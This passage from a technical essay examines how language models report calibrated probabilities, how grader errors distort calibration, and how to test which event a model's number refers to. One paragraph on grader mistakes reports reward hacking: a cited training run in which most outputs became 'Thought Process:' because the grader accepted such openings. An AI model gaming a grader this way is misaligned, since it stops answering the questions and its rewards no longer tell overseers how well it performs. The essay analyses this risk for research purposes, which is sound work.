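If a model gives only one diagnosis, with a confidence of 0.4, a doctor would also like to know how the other 0.6 is divided among the alternatives. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to list three different answers in one response, with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average of the three Brier scores, so each Brier score has a weight of one third. An answer with a 0.4 chance of being right, stated with a confidence of 0.4, earns an average of 0.4 − 0.24/3 = 0.32.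 A deliberately wrong answer earns at most 0, when its stated confidence is 0, so the model has no reason to include one.

On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can count as correct, the list-writing model gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per case. Three responses sampled from a single-answer model trained by ordinary RLCR averaged 0.65 and used nearly three times as much text. However, the list-writing model's first diagnosis was right in only 43 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for the single-answer model. On programming problems, the list-writing model was better on both measures.

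The confidences were well calibrated on DDXPlus, where the calibration error for the first answer was 0.01. On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, that error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model's three confidences tended to sum to 1, although the list contained the right answer for fewer than 30 percent of questions. Reinforcement learning could in principle have corrected this but did not, perhaps because the model rarely produced confidences with a smaller sum.

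Confidences that sum to 1 would make sense if the model had been asked how likely each answer is, given that one of the three is right. In this experiment, the first answer was right 19 percent of the time, and one of the three was right 27 percent of the time. The average confidence in the first answer should therefore be 0.19, but given that one of the three is right, it would be 0.19/0.27, or about 0.70.

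Listing several answers does not remove ambiguity from the question. A model that has learned two dates for the end of the Second World War might give "September 1945" a confidence of 0.6 and "May 1945" a confidence of 0.4. If the grader accepts only one date, these are the model's probabilities for which date is in the answer key. If the grader accepts both, the correct confidence is 1 for each.

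### Calibrated to the grader

The theorems for all these rewards concern the grader's verdict, and graders make mistakes. Let p be the probability that an answer is really right, a the probability that the grader accepts a right answer, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If its mistakes depend on nothing else, the best confidence is

ap + b(1 − p)

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such grading mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. The table gives the best confidence under each checker.

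| Probability that the answer is right | Best confidence with the rule-based checker | Best confidence with the language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The strict checker makes the model look underconfident by a constant factor. The judge raises low confidences and lowers high ones, so under its grading even a worthless answer should get a confidence of 0.34.

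*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) likewise describes rule-based checkers as too strict and language-model judges as too generous. Gupta and Joshi found that this pattern is common but has exceptions. One model-based grader rejected 39.2 percent of right answers and accepted 2.0 percent of wrong ones, and tests for computer programs often pass faulty ones.

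The same rule can accept an incomplete answer and reject a complete one. For TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted an answer if the harmonic mean of two shares exceeded 0.5: the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "September 1945", the answer "1945" scores 0.67 and passes, although it omits the month. If the reference is "May 1945", the answer "The war in Europe ended in May 1945" scores only 0.40 and fails, because most of its words are not in the reference.

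*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured how wrong labels affect the confidence of a classifier trained on labelled examples rather than rewards. With clean labels, the classifier's average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy. With 10, 20 or 40 percent of the labels replaced at random, its average confidence was 4.6, 12.3 or 24.3 points below its accuracy. Each figure comes from one run. The final adjustment of the confidences also used wrong labels, so the experiment does not show how much of the change came from the training itself.

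Anyone who knows a and b can reverse the formula. A confidence of 0.54 under the judge in the table corresponds to (0.54 − 0.336)/(0.838 − 0.336), or about 0.4. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two rates from a sample marked by both people and the judge. But a single pair of rates may not fit every question. One grader in the survey by Gupta and Joshi rejected 49.0 percent of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of right answers to the easiest quarter.

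A grader's mistakes can also change which answer the model gives. Under RLCR, an answer that the grader accepts with probability q earns an average reward of q² when the model states a confidence of q, whether or not the answer is true. If the grader accepts some stock phrase 80 percent of the time, writing that phrase with a confidence of 0.80 earns 0.64 on average, while an honest attempt accepted 40 percent of the time earns 0.16 with a confidence of 0.40. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run, without confidences, in which 94 percent of a model's outputs became "Thought Process:" because the grader tended to accept such openings. If the model had also stated its confidence, it could have been perfectly calibrated to the grader's decisions without answering the questions.

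Damani and colleagues reduced this risk on mathematics by keeping only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost without error. For HotpotQA, they trained with exact matching, but they used a language model to judge answers on four of the six other question sets. Some of the calibration error of 0.21 on those sets may therefore come from the change of grader rather than the unfamiliar questions.

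## Checking which event the model's number refers to

A model can be well calibrated against a grader that counts the wrong event, so a good record doesn't show which event the model's probability refers to. The asker can learn more by asking the model further questions. Most of the tests below need only the model's answers, so the asker can run them before the show takes place.

### Asking for a restatement

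The simplest test is to ask the model what would have to happen at the show for the answer to be Yes. If it replies that she must sing at least one song, its number probably refers to the strict reading. If it describes the wrong show, the asker has found a mistake he might not have thought to check for. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to say whether a question is ambiguous and, if so, to list its interpretations. These can supply readings for the next test.

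Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability various words stand for. When one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to explain its answer for "almost certain", it once answered 1 percent. Its explanation showed that it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing, a mistake that the request for an explanation may have caused. The asker should therefore also collect numbers in sessions that don't ask the model to restate the event.

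Relying on the model's restatement also raises a philosophical problem. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that the meaning of an ambiguous sentence depends on the speaker's intentions. If a model has no intentions, its restatement cannot report what it intended. The other tests avoid this problem because they use only the pattern of the model's numbers.

### Asking about each reading separately

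The asker next puts three versions of the question to the model in separate sessions: the original, or *bare*, question, one with the strict reading written out, and one with the loose reading written out. In a single session, the explicit versions could draw the model's attention to the ambiguity, or the model could adjust later answers to fit earlier ones.

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, used this design for database queries rather than probabilities. For each of 204 ambiguities, they wrote one request that left the interpretation open and one for each interpretation. One of the open requests was for "the average rental price per day" of some films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the average of the two daily prices is $2.00, but the average price divided by the average duration is $1.50.

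The prompt told the models to give alternatives when a request left a choice open. Even so, four recent models returned both interpretations in only 15 to 58 percent of the cases where they could compute both. When a model missed an interpretation, it could compute that interpretation on request 72 to 94 percent of the time. A model's failure to mention an interpretation is therefore weak evidence that it can't answer under that interpretation.

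The three questions must differ only in the ambiguous phrase. Xu and colleagues found that a model writing such requests often changed something else, such as a filter, so they checked every set with code and two reviewing models, then manually reviewed the sets that passed.

In the singer example, suppose the model answers 0.20 to the explicit strict question and 0.70 to the explicit loose one. An answer of 0.20 to the ambiguous question then suggests the strict reading, and 0.70 suggests the loose one. An answer of 0.85 fits neither reading, nor any average of the two. If the model answers 0.20 to both explicit questions, it may not be distinguishing them. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) notes that two models may be able to produce different valid answers to the same ambiguous question.

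### When the bare answer falls in between

Suppose the bare question gets 0.34. The model may have averaged the two readings, with a weight w on the loose one:

0.70w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.34

This gives w = 0.14/0.50 = 0.28. But any bare answer between 0.20 and 0.70 gives a weight between 0 and 1, so finding such a weight is not evidence of averaging.

A third reading of "perform", singing or dancing in a featured role, fits the model's number equally well. If the probability that she has a featured dance without singing is 0.14, the probability under this reading is 0.20 + 0.14 = 0.34. The number could also be an average of the probabilities under all three readings. For example, weights of 0.36 on the strict reading, 0.50 on the featured one and 0.14 on the loose one also give 0.34.

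The asker can separate these explanations by describing what happens at the show and asking how likely it is that the answer to the original question is Yes.

| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Answer if the model averages two readings | Answer under the third reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sings | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| She has a featured dance but does not sing | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1 |
| She only dances in the background | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0 |
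| She does neither | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about a show where she only dances in the background can distinguish averaging from the third reading. An answer near 0.28 supports averaging, and an answer near 0 supports the third reading. Asking simply about a show where she dances without singing would not help, because featured dances make up 0.14/0.50 of those shows, so the answer would also be 0.28 under the third reading.

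The asker can test the distinction between featured and background dancing only after he has thought of it. Restatements of the question may suggest it, and so may the individual answers to the bare question. For example, if the model answers close to 0.20 in the 72 percent of sessions where it reads the question strictly, and close to 0.70 in the 28 percent where it reads it loosely, the average is about 0.34, but no single answer is near that average.

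### Checking that the numbers fit together

Probabilities of related events must satisfy some simple rules, whatever happens at the show:

- An event and its complement sum to 1. If singing has a probability of 0.20, not singing has 0.80.
- A strict reading never has a higher probability than a loose reading that contains it.
- Parts that do not overlap add up to the whole. Singing at 0.20 and only dancing at 0.50 make 0.70 for the loose reading.

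The asker should first apply these checks to questions that spell out each reading. If the model reads "Will the singer perform?" loosely and "Will the singer not perform?" strictly, its answers are 0.70 and 0.80, which sum to 1.50 even though its probabilities for singing and dancing could still be coherent. If the explicit questions pass the checks and the ambiguous ones fail, a change of reading is the likely cause.

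Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran a larger version of these checks on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and on Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. They used 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions, each with exactly one applicable label out of three. For example, a sentence could imply a second sentence, contradict it, or do neither. For each label, they asked the models whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked once per item which label applied.

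The table gives the results for Jev and for Qwen's next-word probabilities.

| Check | Coherent answers | Jev | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 of "X" plus "not X" | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| Average sum over the three labels | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Average difference between "not X" and "Y or Z" | 0 | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| Share of checks in which a part exceeds the whole by more than 0.05 | 0 | 8.4% | 14.5% |

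Qwen gave both a statement and its negation a probability below 0.5 in 196 of 480 pairs, so the probabilities in each of those pairs summed to less than 1. When Li and colleagues had it state its probabilities instead, the sums differed from 1 by 0.122 on average and tended to be too high. The incoherence therefore depends partly on how researchers obtain the probabilities.

Some of the incoherence may also come from sensitivity to wording. "Not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same event here, but Jev's answers to them differed by almost as much as its answers deviated from the complement rule. Li and colleagues did not test paraphrases of their questions, so they cannot say how much rewording a question without changing its meaning would have affected the answers.

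A weighted version of the third rule checks an event's overall probability against its probabilities with and without an added fact. Suppose the organisers list the singer with probability 0.20, and she sings with probability 0.50 if she is listed and 0.125 if she is not. Her overall probability of singing must then be 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.20. Yamin and colleagues applied this check to medical cases by adding one fact about the patient. The language models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical model fitted to the data.

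Incoherence is common in forecasting too. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured it on stock-market questions by the profit a trader could make from a model's inconsistent forecasts, and the profit was often sizable. Training a model to forecast may improve its results on some consistency checks and worsen them on others. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), such training reduced one measure of inconsistency by 15 percent overall, but violations of the complement rule rose from 0.043 to 0.063.

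### Naming a scoring rule

The asker can repeat the questions with an added sentence saying that the answers will be graded by the Brier score. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a model that was already reporting its probability should not change its answer. If the answer does change, the model may be responding to the payoff, reading the question differently, or reacting to the extra words.

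Yamin and colleagues tried this as part of their study of medical probabilities and decisions. They asked for the probability that a patient would:

- "have moderate or greater structural heart disease"
- "have diabetes/pre-diabetes"
- have a fever of at least 99°F measured orally or 100°F rectally
- "have colic", for a crying infant

The experiment used 200 cases for each question, with five queries per case. The standard prompt asked only for the probabilities of No and Yes. The alternative prompt began with "IMPORTANT", explained that the loss would be the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, and asked for the model's "best probability estimate".

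The table averages the results over the four questions. Its last column comes from the comparison with decisions described in the next subsection.

| Model | Spread of repeated answers (standard deviation) | Typical difference between the two prompts | Reduction in prediction error from adding the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.11 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.07 | 4.9% |
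| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 | 15.2% |

Two independent answers to the same prompt typically differ by about 1.4 times the spread, so random variation alone could explain the differences for the first three models. It is unlikely to explain Llama's, because it would typically produce a difference of about 0.14. The change was clearest for diabetes, where Llama's repeated answers had a spread of 0.04 but its answers to the two prompts differed by 0.25.

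This doesn't show that Llama responded to the payoff, because it may have responded to the wording of the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) used a prompt that gave small open models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for abstaining. When t was 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 made abstaining much more valuable, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

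A better test changes the payoff while keeping the wording nearly the same. The asker can say in one prompt that the score counts double if she sings, and in another that it counts double if she does not. If the model's probability that she sings is 0.20, its best reports are 0.33 and 0.11, respectively. The reports of a model that follows the payoff will move in opposite directions, while those of a model that only reacts to the mention of scoring will probably move the same way. Neither result would show that the model had interpreted "sing" differently.

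### Comparing probabilities with decisions

Yamin and colleagues asked each model whether it could decide if the patient had the condition, and what it would decide if it had to. They classified the result as a positive diagnosis, a negative diagnosis or a refusal to diagnose.

Using a statistical test, they found that for all 16 combinations of model and question, the decisions contained information about the patient's condition that the stated probabilities left out. The table above gives a more practical measure, the reduction in squared prediction error. The uncertainty ranges for the average reductions include zero for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek. Heart disease had the largest average reduction of the four conditions, at 16.3 percent.

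They also tested whether models that stated a higher probability tended to make decisions that make more sense when the condition is present. This pattern was clear in 9 of the 16 combinations, and the data were compatible with a weaker version of it in 6 more. The remaining combination, Llama on fever, clearly violated it.

If a model's decision contains information that its stated probability doesn't, the model may have used a different reading of the question when deciding. For example, if it gives a probability of 0.20 for "Will the singer perform?" but bets on Yes at even odds, it may have used a strict reading for the probability and a loose one for the bet. Alternatively, the stated probability may have left out information that affected the bet. Asking for both the probability and the bet under each explicit reading would help separate these explanations.

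Passing both tests would not show that the model's probability refers to the right event. The diabetes question is whether a patient has diabetes or pre-diabetes, but the data record whether survey respondents said a doctor had told them they did. Suppose a model's decisions depend only on its stated probability that the patient has the disease. Once that probability is known, the decision gives no further information about either the disease or the reported diagnosis, so the model passes the first test whichever of the two outcomes the researchers record. The second test does not use the recorded outcome. Yamin and colleagues describe passing as closer to failing to disprove the stated belief than to proving it.

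### When the model answers in words

A model may call an event "unlikely" or "possible" instead of giving a number. Converting these words to numbers can also produce differences that make it look as if the model interpreted the event differently. Petridis and colleagues gave each of 19 models 11 such expressions, ten times each, and asked for a number from 0 to 100. They compared the results with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

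The models ranked the words in the same order as people, but generally gave higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. If a model's answer is that a song is "possible", a reader who applies the human average will be about 14 points below the model's number. This gap is as large as the one between 0.20 and 0.34 in the singer example, and it is unrelated to the meaning of "perform".

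Each model also chose a word for a number and later turned that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Mistral-7B by 27.0. Always answering 50 would miss by about 25. Some error is unavoidable because a few words must cover the whole scale.

The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" summed to about 96, compared with 85 for people. Neither total necessarily violates the complement rule, because the two words need not stand for probabilities that sum to 100. Asking for numbers in every session avoids having to interpret the words.

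### Three faults that look alike

If the model answers 0.34 where the asker expected 0.20, the difference can come from a different reading of the question, incoherent probabilities or random variation between runs. With the spread of about 0.10 that Yamin and colleagues found, one answer to the bare question and one to the strict question would typically differ by 0.14 through chance alone. Averaging ten sessions for each question reduces this to about 0.045, so a remaining difference of 0.14 would need another explanation.

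Random variation can also make a coherent model look incoherent. If the answers for "she sings" and "she does not sing" each have a spread of 0.10 and come from separate sessions, a model that is coherent on average will typically give two answers whose sum differs from 1 by about 0.11. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice to measure this effect. They estimated that the sum would be off by 0.013 for a coherent system with Jev's variation, far less than the 0.064 they observed.

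| Test | Different reading | Incoherent probabilities | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the bare question | answers gather at one value, or at a few if the reading changes | no typical pattern | answers scatter around an average |
| Average many answers to the explicit questions | the sums are right | the sums are still wrong | the sums are right |
| Ask about specific scenarios | answers show what counts as Yes | answers may not combine to give the bare answer | averages combine to give the bare answer |

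A model can have all three faults at once. It may also misread an explicit question, so a sum that is still wrong after averaging does not prove incoherence. Rewording the explicit questions and averaging again is a useful check.

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes an older method that makes a similar separation automatically. The method generates several clarifications of a question and collects answers to each. If the answers differ between clarifications, it attributes that disagreement to the question's ambiguity. It attributes the uncertainty that remains within each clarification mostly to the model. Poor clarifications make this separation less reliable.

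### Coherent answers about the wrong event

Suppose the singer has shows on Friday and Saturday. The asker means Saturday's show, but the model takes "the show" to mean Friday's. For Friday, it assigns probability 0.40 to her singing, 0.35 to her only dancing and 0.25 to her doing neither. It therefore answers 0.40 for the strict reading (she sings), 0.75 for the loose one (she sings or dances) and 0.60 for not singing. These probabilities add up correctly, and the strict reading is less probable than the loose one, even though all three answers are about the wrong show.

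No check of this kind could reveal the mistake, because replacing Saturday with Friday in every question leaves the logical relations unchanged. An event and its complement are still complements, and any outcome that meets the strict reading still meets the loose one. The rules of probability constrain how the numbers relate to each other, so the probabilities for any show satisfy them.

A model can be coherent without using any information about the case. Li and colleagues point out that a model would pass all their checks if it answered 1/3 to every question about one label and 2/3 to every question about its complement. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) compared models of different sizes and found that some of the apparent improvement in coherence came from larger models becoming "more confidently degenerate", which its measure could not distinguish from real improvement.

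The asker can check whether the model's probability refers to the right show by adding a fact that affects only that show. If he adds that the organisers have cancelled Saturday's show, the probability of a performance there should fall to about zero, but a model answering about Friday's show may still give 0.40. Similarly, if he adds that the singer has lost her voice but can still dance, the probability should fall sharply under the strict reading, which requires her to sing, and much less under the loose one. This check works even when two readings start with the same probability, but the asker must first think of an event that the model might have confused with the one he meant.
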